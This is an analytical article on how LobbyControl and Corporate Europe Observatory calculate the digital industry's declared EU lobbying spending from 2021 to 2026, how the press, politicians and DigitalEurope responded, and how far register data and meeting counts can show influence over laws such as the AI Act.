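# How LobbyControl's reports on Big Tech's AI lobbying were received and criticised

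## What do LobbyControl's reports claim, and how are the figures made?

LobbyControl is a German campaign group that tracks lobbying in Berlin and Brussels and argues for stricter rules on it. Since 2021, it and the Brussels group Corporate Europe Observatory have published a series of reports on how much technology companies spend on lobbying European Union institutions, whom they meet there and what they ask for. The first appeared while the EU was negotiating two laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Later reports deal increasingly with artificial intelligence, especially the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. News outlets often quote the spending totals. What these totals mean depends on how they are calculated, and the method is simple enough to follow by hand.

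### Two campaign groups with a stake in the subject

LobbyControl and its co-publisher, Corporate Europe Observatory, are openly advocacy groups. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), the first report of the series, ends by describing Corporate Europe Observatory as a group "working to expose and challenge the disproportionate influence" of corporations over EU policy, and LobbyControl as a non-profit that informs the public about lobbying and argues for a transparent democracy. Both groups also lobby, so they have entries in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that lobby its institutions. Nearly all the figures in their reports come from this register.

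LobbyControl discloses its finances most fully in its entry in the German register for lobbying the parliament and government. In that entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the group lists membership fees as its largest source of income for 2025, followed by donations. It had 8,590 members at the end of that year, all of them individuals. It reported spending between €410,001 and €420,000 on lobbying in Germany, with the equivalent of 2.82 full-time staff. It also listed eleven changes to law or practice that it wants, such as making ministers wait 36 months instead of 18 before they may take lobbying jobs. Foundations also contribute, and Bank and colleagues name the Schöpflin Stiftung, a German foundation, as a current supporter in 2021.

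LobbyControl's counting rule tends to make its totals smaller. The rule is still worth checking closely, because the group campaigns for tighter regulation of lobbying and so has an interest in large totals.

### What companies declare, and what LobbyFacts does with it

The European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, run the Transparency Register together. Of its more than 17,500 entries, over 8,250 belong to companies and trade associations and fewer than 4,750 to non-governmental organisations. No law obliges anyone to register, but in practice a serious lobbyist has little choice. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU’s ear?* explains that since December 2024 more than 1,400 Commission officials may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish those meetings.

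Companies and trade associations declare their interests, their lobbying staff and their yearly lobby spending, which is given as a range. Consultancies and law firms report what each client pays them. Since September 2021, organisations that regard themselves as non-commercial have declared their total budget and main funders, but not their lobbying budget. This source therefore cannot be used to compare the lobby spending of the technology industry and its critics euro for euro. The two groups object to these different rules and want every registrant, presumably including themselves, to declare a lobbying budget.

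Registrants must update their entries once a year, but on no fixed date, and the official site does not keep past figures in a form that is easy to compare. LobbyFacts, a database that LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory run jointly, has collected the register's data every day since 2012, and the comparisons over time depend on that archive. Each total still reflects the register on a single day and combines declarations for different financial years, some of them a year or two old.

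### From ranges to a total

Bank and colleagues first had to decide who belongs to the digital industry. In April 2021 they filtered the register for companies and groups with an interest in "digital economy and society", which gave 1,277 names. They kept those whose business depends on digital goods or services, and dropped most banks, consultancies, publishers and broadcasters. They then added companies the filter missed, from a Forbes list of large digital companies and from the membership lists of trade associations such as DigitalEurope, whether or not those members had registered.

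The 2021 report estimates spending by taking the lower end of each organisation's declared range, except in the lowest range, €0 to €9,999, where it uses the midpoint of about €5,000 because the lower end is zero. The following example applies these rules to an invented industry of five organisations.

| Invented organisation | Declared lobby spending | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| App start-up | €0–9,999 | €5,000 |
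| Games company | €50,000–99,999 | €50,000 |
| Cloud company | €400,000–499,999 | €400,000 |
| Chip designer with no register entry | none | €0 |
| Carmaker that belongs to a digital association | €300,000–399,999 | €0 |

The published result would be five organisations and €455,000. The first three could have spent anything from €450,000 to just under €610,000, so the figure is very near the minimum their declarations allow. The exception for tiny budgets hardly matters, because it would have added only about €3 million even if all 612 organisations in the 2021 report had fallen into the lowest range.

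The ranges make a single company's spending look more volatile than it is. If the cloud company's spending rose from €495,000 to €505,000, its counted amount would rise from €400,000 to €500,000. This effect should largely average out over hundreds of entries, but it can distort a comparison of one company across two years.

The example includes its last two rows because the real count has many like them. Of the 612 organisations in 2021, 69 worked mainly in other sectors, 84 had no register entry, and another 18 had an entry but gave no spending. The sum excludes all of these. The total of €97 million therefore comes from at most 510 organisations, and perhaps from as few as 441, depending on how far the groups overlap. The report's summary is imprecise in describing 612 organisations as spending the money "together". This does not inflate the total, but it prevents readers from working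 out a reliable average per organisation.

### The series from 2021 to 2025

The two groups have repeated the count every two years. For 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) gives €113 million and 651 organisations, using the same rule for ranges. For 2025, TechCentral.ie (2025) reports €151 million and 733 organisations. A German news article, translated as *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, confirms that the groups again took the lower end of each range and used €5,000 for the lowest one.

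| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations counted | 612 | 651 | 733 |
| Declared lobby spending | €97m | €113m | €151m |
| Share of the ten largest spenders | over €32m | €40m | €49m |
| Lobbyists (full-time equivalents) | not comparable | 699 | 890 |

Stieffatre (2025) reports in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* that spending rose by 16.5% in the first two years and 33.6% in the next two, or 55.6% over the four. Part of the increase came from a longer list of organisations, which grew by a fifth. Stieffatre mentions OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI among the recent arrivals in Brussels.

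Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, gives the figure for the ten largest spenders in 2025, with Meta first at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each. The ten account for only €9 million of the €38 million increase since 2023, and the rest came from smaller spenders. This is a little surprising because the headlines are about "Big Tech", which in these reports usually means Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. The ten largest still make up about a third of the total, as they did in 2021, so spending grew across the industry and not just among its largest companies.

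The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* gives a count of 890 full-time lobbyists. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that 437 of the industry's lobbyists hold badges that let them into the European Parliament. Bank and colleagues counted 1,452 lobbyists in 2021, but that appears to be a headcount that includes many people who lobby only part of the time, so comparing it with the later figures would wrongly suggest a steep fall.

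None of these totals measures lobbying on AI alone, because each company declares a single annual amount that covers all its lobbying in Brussels, from data protection to competition law. Microsoft, for example, has pressed the Commission for quicker environmental permits for data centres.

Bank and colleagues claim that technology spends more on EU lobbying than any other single sector. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) rounds the first total up to "nearly €100 million" and says it "dwarfs all other lobby spending by the private sector", which gives the impression that the industry outspends all the others combined. The narrower claim must be right, because LobbyControl itself later put all EU lobbying at €1.3 billion a year, most of it by companies and their associations.

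### Why €73 million in 2026 is not a fall

LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), published with Corporate Europe Observatory in June, ranks the biggest corporate lobbyists across all sectors and puts technology's spending at €73 million. This figure isn't directly comparable with the €151 million reported a few months earlier, because the league includes only companies and associations that declare €1 million or more. After the two groups removed 16 entries that looked implausibly high, 173 remained, only 23 of them in technology. The league leaves out the other 700 or so organisations in the 2025 count.

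Spending rose at the companies that appear in both counts. Amazon went from €7 million to €9 million and Apple from €7 million to €8 million. Meta is listed at "€10 million+", and the total uses the lower end, so it leaves out anything Meta spends above €10 million. The 23 technology organisations together declare 57.8% more than in 2020.

LobbyControl calculates that growth rate by taking today's big spenders and looking up what the same organisations declared in the past. This biases the rate upwards, because a company that has since cut its budget below €1 million drops out of the comparison. The bias is probably modest for technology, where the number of organisations above the threshold has not grown since 2020.

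The cut-off also affects how large technology's lead appears. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory told The Brussels Times that the ten largest digital spenders spent three times as much as the ten largest in pharmaceuticals, finance and cars. Technology has the biggest individual budgets in the 2026 league, but finance is close behind in total, with €66.75 million, because more of its organisations, 37 in all, are above the threshold.

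### Spending, access and getting one's way

The reports make three claims, often without distinguishing between them. One is that the industry spends more than it used to. The series supports this about as well as companies' own declarations can.

Another claim is that the industry gets more access to decision-makers, through contact such as recorded meetings. For January to June 2025, the study counts 146 meetings with high-level Commission staff and 232 with members of the European Parliament, according to passages quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple spent $8M lobbying the EU last year and had 76 meetings*. These counts cover only "Big Tech", which the study breaks down into five companies, not all 733 organisations. Amazon had the most meetings with the Commission, at 43, and Meta had the most with the Parliament, at 63. The five companies' Commission meetings add up to 170, more than the total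 of 146, presumably because some meetings included more than one of them.

The 2025 figure works out at more than one meeting every working day. *Is Big Tech Lobbying You?*, an earlier briefing by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory for members of the European Parliament, counted 659 high-level Commission meetings by the ten largest digital companies since December 2019, or one every two working days, and it covered more companies than the 2025 figure. Some of the difference may just reflect better records, because the wider duty to publish meetings began only in December 2024. There is firmer evidence that companies get more access than civil society. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 participants in five workshops that the Commission held before drafting its Digital Omnibus, the November 2025 proposals to amend the AI Act, data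 protection law and other digital rules.

The boldest claim, that the industry gets its way, has become stronger over the years. In 2021 Bank and colleagues mostly described the companies' aims, which were to have as few hard rules as possible and to weaken those they could not block. In 2023 Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory warned that lobbying "threatens to fatally water down" the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. By June 2026 the two groups were writing that lobbyists get "bigger results than ever before".

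In the most recent version, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, from October 2026, Duffy and Vranken (2026) argue that the Digital Omnibus largely matched the positions of the big technology companies. This judgement goes back to the groups' January 2026 comparison of lobby papers with the proposals. Early in 2026, while Cyprus chaired the Council, several member states began to reverse parts of the plan. In March, Meta lobbyist Martin Ruby wrote to a Danish official that he had heard of this and asked for time to discuss it. In October, with Ireland now in the chair, the governments agreed on a text that restored many of the Commission's data protection proposals. Duffy and Vranken find many of the industry's central messages in that text.

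Ruby's email is good evidence that Meta was worried and wanted a conversation, but much weaker evidence that the conversation changed anyone's position. In the strict sense, lobbying has influence only if a decision would have been different without it, and neither a budget nor a list of meetings shows that.

### What the authors want

The demands predate the AI debate and go well beyond it. Bank and colleagues asked in 2021 for a stronger and better-staffed Transparency Register, for think tanks to disclose their funders, and for an independent ethics committee with power to punish officials who break the rules on moving into industry jobs. They wanted the Commission and the Parliament to consider capping lobby meetings as soon as one side dominates, and they wanted officials to seek out small companies, academics and civil society groups. They also called for a ban on surveillance-based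 advertising and for legal tools to break up the largest platforms.

The 2026 league is shorter and more pointed about lobbying itself. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory want a legally binding register, with real penalties for false figures, and an end to privileged access for industry. They also want "lobby firewalls", rules that keep commercial interests away from certain decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025) proposed them for climate and pollution policy, and the 2026 edition extends the idea to digital rights. The two groups model the firewalls on the EU's existing commitment to shield its decisions from the tobacco industry, though they call that commitment "very imperfectly implemented".

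## How did the press, politicians and industry respond?

Most news outlets attribute the spending figures to campaign groups, but few explain what the figures cover. Among politicians, German Greens who want stricter lobbying rules have used the figures most openly. DigitalEurope, a trade association in Brussels, has given the fullest industry response. It objects to how the groups describe its members and aims but does not challenge the spending totals.

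### Coverage in 2021 and 2025

The Reuters story *Google, Facebook, Microsoft top EU lobbying spending* (Foo, 2021) identified Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl as campaign groups, and Euronews (2021) also named both. The Times article *Big Tech dominates lobbying in Brussels* gave the €97 million figure as fact in its first sentence but did not introduce the "transparency campaigners" behind it until two paragraphs later. It also quoted Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, who wanted the EU institutions to "limit the power of big tech". He was commenting on the companies' power and had not checked the figure.

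The National went further in *Google, Microsoft and Facebook spent millions influencing the EU’s digital policies* (2021), writing that Google had spent its money "in an effort to manipulate" EU policy. A register entry lists only an amount and interests, so it can't show that Google was trying to manipulate policy.

Computer Weekly's *Tech sector spends nearly €100m a year lobbying the EU* covered the 2021 report in more depth. It cited the European figures alongside research by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, which had found that Facebook and Amazon spent more on lobbying and campaign contributions than any other US companies. It also quoted a reaction from Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups, who said technology companies had "unparalleled platforms to lobby for de-regulation" of AI, at the expense of groups that wanted limits on surveillance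 and discrimination.

Yet the same Computer Weekly article began by saying that "Big tech" spends the €97 million. The whole digital industry spends that sum, and the article later quoted the finding that three quarters of the companies had budgets below €200,000. Attributing the full amount to Big Tech is probably the most common mistake in the coverage, and the campaign groups encourage it by putting "Big Tech" in their titles.

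Neither The Times nor Computer Weekly printed a company's response in 2021, though Technology Magazine's *Study* quoted someone defending their organisation's "clear policies". Reporters made more effort in 2025. Kroet, writing for Euronews, used the word "claims" in both the headline and the first sentence, and asked Meta, Microsoft and Apple for comment. The Brussels Times contacted the ten largest spenders and the Commission, and printed answers from Amazon and DigitalEurope.

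The technology press focused mostly on Apple. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* attributed Apple's €7 million in lobbying spending to 2025, while 9to5Mac gave the same figure for "last year". 9to5Mac also credited the research to Corporate Europe Observatory alone. *Lobbying in Brussels hits record high amid regulatory overhaul* (Dufeal, 2026) likewise credited only Corporate Europe Observatory for the joint report of June 2026.

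### Confusion over the year

The disagreement over Apple's year returned on a larger scale in June 2026, when the two groups published their ranking of the biggest corporate lobbyists. Each of the 173 entries was the latest yearly amount declared by 11 May 2026. Together they totalled €381.75 million, including €73 million for the technology sector.

In May 2026, a company whose financial year runs from January to December could declare its spending for 2025, but if it had not yet updated its entry, the register still showed its spending for 2024. The European Biogas Association, which is too small for the league, still had a 2024 budget in its entry that month. The €381.75 million is therefore probably mostly spending from 2025, with some from 2024. It cannot be the total for 2026, because more than half the year was still to come.

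News outlets nevertheless dated it in three ways:

- The news agency AFP treated it as a forecast. AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) had businesses "set to spend this year" at least €381.7 million. The Italian outlet L'Indipendente, in *Nel 2026 le principali lobby spenderanno 381 milioni per influenzare le politiche* (2026), wrote that Meta had planned a budget of €10 million.
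- Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, treated it as money already spent in 2026. Pisonero Hernández, in *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, used the past tense for a year that was not half over. The service had been more careful in 2021, when Agence Europe's *Technology industry spends big money to influence EU institutions* gave the period as 2019 to 2020.
- Die Zeit dated it to the previous year. Eydlin (2026), in *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen*, drew on the German news agency dpa, and the wording probably came from there, since dpa's financial service opened its own story, *Analyse* (2026), in much the same way.

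Die Zeit came closest to dating the spending correctly. LobbyControl and its partner are partly to blame for the confusion, because they write of "this 2026 lobby spend" in the main text and explain only in the appendix that declared budgets "are historical". Three months later, AFP repeated the mistake in a story that the Bangladeshi agency BSS carried as *From potato chips to silicon chips* (2026), writing that businesses "were set this year to pour" the money into lobbying.

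The error changes the amount very little, since these organisations' declared spending had risen by only 7.8% in a year. But a reader of AFP or L'Indipendente would think that companies had announced how much they planned to spend in the coming months, when they had only reported past spending.

The Belgian broadcaster BRF made a smaller error in *Unternehmen geben deutlich mehr Geld für EU-Lobbyarbeit aus*, saying that the Transparency Register is binding on companies. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complain that it is not. Their main demand is to make it binding, which makes no sense to anyone who believes it already is.

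In June, AFP added useful context by citing an April report in which Investigate Europe, a cooperative of journalists, said the EU had copied wording from technology lobbyists into rules that let data centres keep their environmental impact secret. AFP added that "Brussels denied the claim". It also noted that the EU Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had criticised the Commission in 2025 for working too closely with industry on cuts to sustainability rules. AFP's story includes no comment from the companies it names.

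### A newspaper makes its own count

In October 2026 the Financial Times published its own count of meetings, made by comparing the Transparency Register with the meeting records of the Parliament and the Commission. Andersen (2026) reports the results in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, for the Swedish outlet Realtid. Since the European election of June 2024, Google and its subsidiaries had held 302 meetings with EU decision-makers, Apple 257 and Amazon 239. No European company had as many. Google had met decision-makers 22 times about the Digital Omnibus.

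The Financial Times count supports what LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory say about access, and the newspaper isn't campaigning on the issue. But the evidence isn't fully independent, because both counts depend on the same public records. The Financial Times called its numbers estimates because it had found errors and gaps in the records and had to check part of the material by hand. Members of the Parliament had also held about 29,000 meetings with organisations that are not in the register.

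The count also includes figures that the campaign groups would be less likely to publicise. The environmental organisation WWF had 431 meetings and the green transport group Transport & Environment had 410, well ahead of Google and more than any other technology company. Companies and their associations still accounted for more than 63% of all meetings with registered organisations. Andersen notes that environmental groups have struggled to stop changes to EU climate policy despite their many meetings.

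Like the campaigners' figures, this count lost accuracy when it was retold. Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, opens by saying that American technology companies "have more influence" than European ones, which a count of meetings cannot show. Kitson also puts Google's spending at €4.5 million, while Andersen puts it at €5.5–6 million. Kitson's figure is probably a year old, because it is the one the two groups published in 2025, and LobbyControl has since recorded an increase of €1 million.

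Kitson's article also includes a calculation by the Dutch outlet Emerce. Between 2025 and September 2026, American companies had 5.5 Commission meetings per registered company and European companies had 2.4. If Emerce leaves out American groups with a registered address in Europe, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, the American average is only 1.6 times the European one. A few very active companies therefore explain much of the difference.

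### Politicians who use the reports

Daniel Freund, a German Green member of the European Parliament, responded on 11 June 2026, the day the league came out. He coordinates the Greens/EFA group's work on the Parliament's budgetary control committee. In *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026), Freund cited the €382 million and called for a mandatory register and an ethics body that sets standards across all EU institutions. He also wanted the EU to listen to civil society as much as it listens to well-funded lobbyists. These demands are all close to what LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory have asked for since 2021. Like Agence Europe, Freund dated the technology sector's €73 million to 2026, but he did explain that no law obliges lobbyists to register.

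Alexandra Geese, another German Green in the Parliament, told Computer Weekly in 2021 that the first report gave "clear evidence of the disproportionate influence" of large technology companies. The spending figures cannot prove disproportionate influence, but Geese was mainly concerned with the money that companies give to think tanks and universities, which the report also covered. She said that even lawmakers struggle to find academic experts whose institutions take no money from technology companies, and she wanted more independent experts.

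Two politicians from the same national party are weak evidence of wider support. Freund's statement also makes the subject more partisan by blaming right-wing and conservative parties in particular for backing weaker consumer and environmental standards. The Financial Times found a similar divide. Transport & Environment told the newspaper that it had become harder to meet members of the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, which has pushed to reduce paperwork for companies. American companies, by contrast, had met politicians from across the spectrum.

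A conservative could support both a stricter lobby register and lighter rules for business, but the two groups make that harder by presenting the issues as one. In the June report, they describe the Commission's simplification programme as deregulation "masquerading" under another name, so a politician who supports the programme would find it awkward to quote the report.

Officials have said less about the totals. The Commission had not answered The Brussels Times by the time the paper published its 2025 article. The Commission's denial in the data centre case was about Investigate Europe's reporting, not the figures from LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory.

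The groups' research of October 2026 is mainly about the technology companies' own campaign against data protection rules, but Duffy and Vranken also accuse the governments of Germany and Ireland of supporting it. For Germany, they quote a speech from September 2025 by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, at an award ceremony for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Wildberger praised Altman's "unbelievable vision" and promised to give AI the training data it needs, but added that this should go together with respect for authors. Duffy and Vranken quote that remark too, but conclude from his later actions that OpenAI's interests came first. The speech is good evidence of Wildberger's sympathies, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had shaped them, since a minister may want more AI in Germany for reasons of his own.

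### DigitalEurope's answer

Industry's most detailed reply came at the request of the Business and Human Rights Centre, which invites companies to answer allegations against them and publishes what they send. Early in 2026 it invited responses to a January analysis by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory of how lobbyists had shaped the Digital Omnibus, and to a February report on addictive design in social media, which Corporate Europe Observatory published alone.

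DigitalEurope (2026) answered both publications on 23 February in a letter that does not mention LobbyControl. DigitalEurope says Corporate Europe Observatory is wrong to keep describing it as a voice for "only or primarily" Big Tech. Its members are 43 national associations and 120 companies, through which it represents more than 56,000 businesses in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and energy. Large technology companies are "a small part" of this membership. Every member has one vote, every company pays the same fee, and the members develop positions together. DigitalEurope accuses the two publications of focusing on a few companies and "selectively" attributing positions to the association on that basis.

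In the letter, DigitalEurope also says that its proposals on the AI Act and the other digital laws the Commission wants to change mainly seek simpler structures for companies such as machinery makers, health technology providers and energy system operators, which struggle to comply with several laws at once. On data protection, it wants the law to be clearer about when data counts as anonymous and when a company may rely on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using personal data without consent. It also wants the EU's separate rules on the privacy of electronic communications to fit better with general data protection law. According to DigitalEurope, none of this removes core safeguards or weakens anyone's rights. It adds that it follows the EU's transparency rules, publishes its recommendations and remains open to talking with civil society.

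The answer on membership is somewhat convincing. If each of the 163 members has one vote, the five companies usually called Big Tech would hold about 3% of the votes even if all five belonged. Because all members pay the same fee, no company can gain more influence by paying a higher one.

However, formal votes may decide little, because associations often work out the details of a position before voting on it. A company with a large Brussels office can take part in far more of that work than a machinery maker with one lobbyist. Meta has 44 people lobbying the EU, some of them part-time, according to AFP. DigitalEurope says its members draft its positions collectively, but does not explain how.

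The campaign groups base their case on who belongs to DigitalEurope and what it asks for. The membership is easy to confirm. The Brussels Times names Amazon as a member, and Kroet reports that DigitalEurope has "many of the same major tech companies" among its members as appear in the list of top spenders. Checking the claim about its demands would require comparing DigitalEurope's papers with those of the companies. When LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory summarised their January analysis in June, they gave the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and DOT Europe as examples of associations allied with Big Tech, but not DigitalEurope. DigitalEurope does not identify any position that the groups wrongly attributed to it.

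Both sides could be right. A hospital supplier and Meta may ask for the same change to data protection law for different reasons, and the change would help both. Whether it weakens people's rights depends on the wording of the law, not on DigitalEurope's mix of members.

### Who else replied, and who did not

For the January analysis, the Business and Human Rights Centre also approached Google, Meta, Microsoft and several other associations. Google, Meta and DOT Europe did not respond, nor did Microsoft (*Microsoft did not respond*). CCIA told the Centre that it would not comment on either publication, so the title of the Centre's entry, *CCIA did not respond*, is slightly misleading. Not commenting is not an admission, but it leaves DigitalEurope, which says it is mostly not Big Tech, to speak for the whole industry, including Big Tech.

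More companies responded to the February report on addictive design. Apple, Snap and TikTok rejected its claims, as did several associations. LobbyControl did not publish that report, so the companies and associations were not judging its work. Their replies concern the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law that Corporate Europe Observatory accuses the industry of trying to stop. DigitalEurope made its sharpest criticism in this dispute too, saying that Corporate Europe Observatory "mistakenly equates a call for regulatory restraint and coherence" with an attack on human rights protections.

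Chamber of Progress (2026), an American technology policy group with corporate funders, argued that the planned law would duplicate existing ones, and pointed out that the Commission was already acting against TikTok and Shein over addictive design. It also defended its independence by saying that its corporate partners have no vote, whereas DigitalEurope says it is independent of Big Tech because every member has an equal vote.

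### Is this just ordinary lobbying?

The spending totals have drawn milder replies. When The Brussels Times asked about the €151 million in 2025, an Amazon spokesperson said that the company "engages on issues that are important to our customers, sellers" and its various businesses, including by working with trade associations and think tanks and talking to EU officials. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who runs DigitalEurope, said that her association's growth "has been driven by the digitalisation of the European industries", and spoke of "huge concern" among European chief executives about complex rules. After the Financial Times count, Malte Lohan, who heads the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, said that simpler rules are a European concern and not just an American wish.

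They offer a general defence of lobbying that is reasonable as far as it goes, but none of them directly accuses LobbyControl of treating normal contact as undue influence. Officials who write rules for AI systems need to know how those systems work, and companies have a right to explain how a law would affect them. More regulation also gives companies more to lobby about. AFP made this point in September when it called the technology sector's high spending "not surprising", given how many laws the EU has passed for it.

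If lobbying is ordinary and useful, there is little reason for the proposed "lobby firewalls", which would keep technology companies away from decisions on digital rights. But this defence is no argument against a binding register with penalties for false entries, because a company that is proud of its engagement loses nothing by reporting it accurately. It also doesn't address the fact that officials heard mostly from one side, even if every meeting was proper. Of the 271 Commission meetings on the EU's platform laws that the 2021 report covered, 202 were with companies and their associations and only 52 with non-governmental organisations, consumer groups and trade unions.

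Another objection is that LobbyControl is itself an advocacy group. DigitalEurope, Amazon and Chamber of Progress do not raise this objection in their replies, and LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory are open about their advocacy. Corporate Europe Observatory prints its own register number at the back of the June report. The groups' interest in the outcome matters less for the totals, since the companies supply the numbers and anyone can add them up. The two groups' complaints to the register have also led to far larger reductions than additions.

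It matters more for how they present the results. They decide which companies to name and when to call an industry of several hundred organisations "Big Tech". They also wrote in June that higher budgets show companies regard lobbying as an investment "that is paying off", but a company might just as well spend more because it is losing.

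## Can spending and meetings show influence?

Spending and meeting figures show how much effort an industry puts into lobbying and how often officials see its lobbyists, but not whether the lobbying changed any decision. Political scientists have studied this question for decades, and their results don't closely match either the campaigners' account or the industry's. The figures also need checking, because lobbyists write their own register entries.

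### Who checks the Transparency Register?

The European Court of Auditors (2024), the EU's financial watchdog, audited the register for 2019 to 2022. It tested all 12,653 entries on the register in October 2022 and found 27 that gave no yearly lobbying costs, although the rules required them. It also compared the EU grants that lobbyists had declared with the Commission's accounts, and the two matched in only 6 of 135 cases.

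The mismatch over grants matters less for LobbyControl than it seems to, because grants are declared separately and are not counted in the spending totals. But it does show how poorly declarations can match an outside record, and there is no such record for lobbying budgets. For a sample of 100 entries with signs of risk, the auditors checked whether the budget fitted the number of lobbyists in the same entry. That check can expose an absurd figure, but it can't establish what a company spent. The audit therefore shows that few registrants leave the cost field empty, but it gives very little evidence of how many fill it in truthfully.

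The register's secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff in 2022. Over the audited years it checked about a third of registrants annually, and from 2019 to 2021 it removed 24% of those it checked because they were ineligible or had failed to update their data. Its software flags contradictory entries, but staff did not systematically use those flags to decide whom to check. The secretariat also cannot fine anyone, because the register is based on an agreement between the institutions rather than a law. Germany, which has a lobbying law, can impose fines of up to €50,000 for intentional violations.

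The European Court of Auditors concluded that the register gives citizens useful information but contains "inconsistent or incomplete financial data". It wanted the secretariat to check every registrant at least once in three years. The European Commission (2024) replied that the priorities for 2022 to 2024 already included systematic and targeted checks. The Brussels Times' headline, *Auditors slam EU's untransparent transparency register*, was harsher than the audit.

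### A complaint that mostly lowered the figures

In February 2025 LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory published their first ranking of large corporate lobbyists. It covered 162 companies and associations with €343 million between them, as Euronews reported. The two groups then complained to the secretariat about entries that looked too low or too high. According to LobbyControl, the complaint led to changes worth €47.745 million:

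| Change to the register | Amount |
|---|---|
| Additions to entries | €2.45m |
| Reductions to entries | €23.145m |
| Entries removed | €22.15m |

The headline sum adds increases and cuts together, but overall the register's declared spending fell by about €42.8 million. Nine corporate lobbyists had under-reported, and Nestlé and the fertiliser company Yara account for more than half of the increases.

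Subtracting these millions from the technology total would be wrong, because the complaint covered all sectors and the €151 million count for technology came out in October 2025, after the secretariat had reported the outcome in July. But the case shows that single entries can be far too high or far too low, and that nobody had corrected these until two campaign groups complained.

Overstated lobbying budgets are easier to spot than understated ones, so the errors that get caught don't show that lobbyists mostly overstate. An extra zero can push an obscure firm to the top of a ranking, where it looks odd, while a well-known company that declares too little only moves down the list. The two groups discarded 16 of the 189 entries from their 2026 ranking. None of the 16 had a Brussels office or a pass to the European Parliament, and most had few or no high-level meetings.

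Suspiciously low entries are harder to find. Danone, the food company, declares a Brussels office and at least 2.5 full-time lobbyists on a budget of less than €100,000, which leaves under €40,000 per lobbyist before rent. It had previously declared €400,000 to €499,999. The two groups regard this as possible under-reporting and want the secretariat to investigate.

There is one confirmed case from the technology debate. In October 2025 LobbyControl (2025) reported that the register had forced Allied for Startups, an association that presents itself as the policy voice of startups, to correct its entry after a complaint by the two groups. The post called it a "Big Tech front group" that had under-reported its budget for years. Such a correction raises the industry's declared spending without anyone spending more. One association's correction is unlikely to change the €151 million figure much,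 but stricter checks across the whole register could produce some apparent growth.

### How much of the growth is real?

The digital industry's declared lobby spending rose 56% from 2021 to 2025. The number of organisations listed grew by 20%, and average spending per organisation grew by 30% (1.20 × 1.30 = 1.56). Consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a fifth over the same period. After inflation, total spending grew by about 30% and the average by 8%.

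Even the 8% depends on which organisations are counted. The 2021 count included 84 organisations without a register entry, which added nothing to the spending total. For 2023, the industry blog Xpert.Digital gives 565 registered organisations, while Corporate Europe Observatory gives a total of 651. The difference of 86 is close to the 84 unregistered organisations in 2021, so the lower figure probably leaves out unregistered organisations. Xpert.Digital also describes all 733 organisations in the 2025 count as registered. If this is right, the 2025 count should be compared with the 528 registered organisations in 2021.

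| Change from 2021 to 2025 | All 612 organisations in 2021 | Only the 528 registered in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of organisations | +20% | +39% |
| Average declared spending | €158,000 to €206,000 | €184,000 to €206,000 |
| Growth of the average | +30% | +12% |
| Growth of the average after inflation | +8% | −7% |

Xpert.Digital is a weak source, and the second column is based on a guess about how the groups drew up their lists. The total grows equally in both columns. But if the second column is right, the industry's lobbying grew because many more organisations took part, and the typical newcomer was small.

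Among the largest companies, Amazon's declared spending grew about fivefold from €1.75 million between 2020 and the 2026 ranking, and Apple's grew fourfold from €2 million. Inflation explains almost none of that growth. But some of the newly registered companies may have already been lobbying for years, and the Commission's stricter meeting rules of December 2024 gave small companies a good reason to register.

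The register offers no good way to tell whether lobbying spending by the industry's critics grew as fast as the industry's own. Until September 2021, every registrant had to estimate its lobbying costs, but non-commercial organisations have since declared only their total budgets.

The European Chemical Industry Council's entry shows that it spends €12.29 million on lobbying out of a total budget of €47.3 million. Comparing its lobbying costs with the whole budget of an environmental group, including nature reserves and membership magazines, would make the environmental group look far more powerful than it is.

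The figures for non-governmental organisations are inconsistent. The auditors found that 1,207 of 3,529 had declared that they represent their own or their members' interests. These organisations follow the same rules as companies, so they don't have to name their funders. Registrants choose the category themselves, and the auditors found no sign that the secretariat had systematically checked the older declarations.

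### What meetings add

Meetings are closer to decisions than budgets are. The Financial Times count of meetings from October 2026 supports the claim that large American technology companies have unusually good access. Google had 302 meetings, more than even TotalEnergies, Volkswagen and Airbus.

The same count weakens the case for using spending as a measure of access. Amazon declares €9–10 million a year by Andersen's figures, far more than Google, yet it had 63 fewer meetings. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a bigger budget does not automatically bring more meetings.

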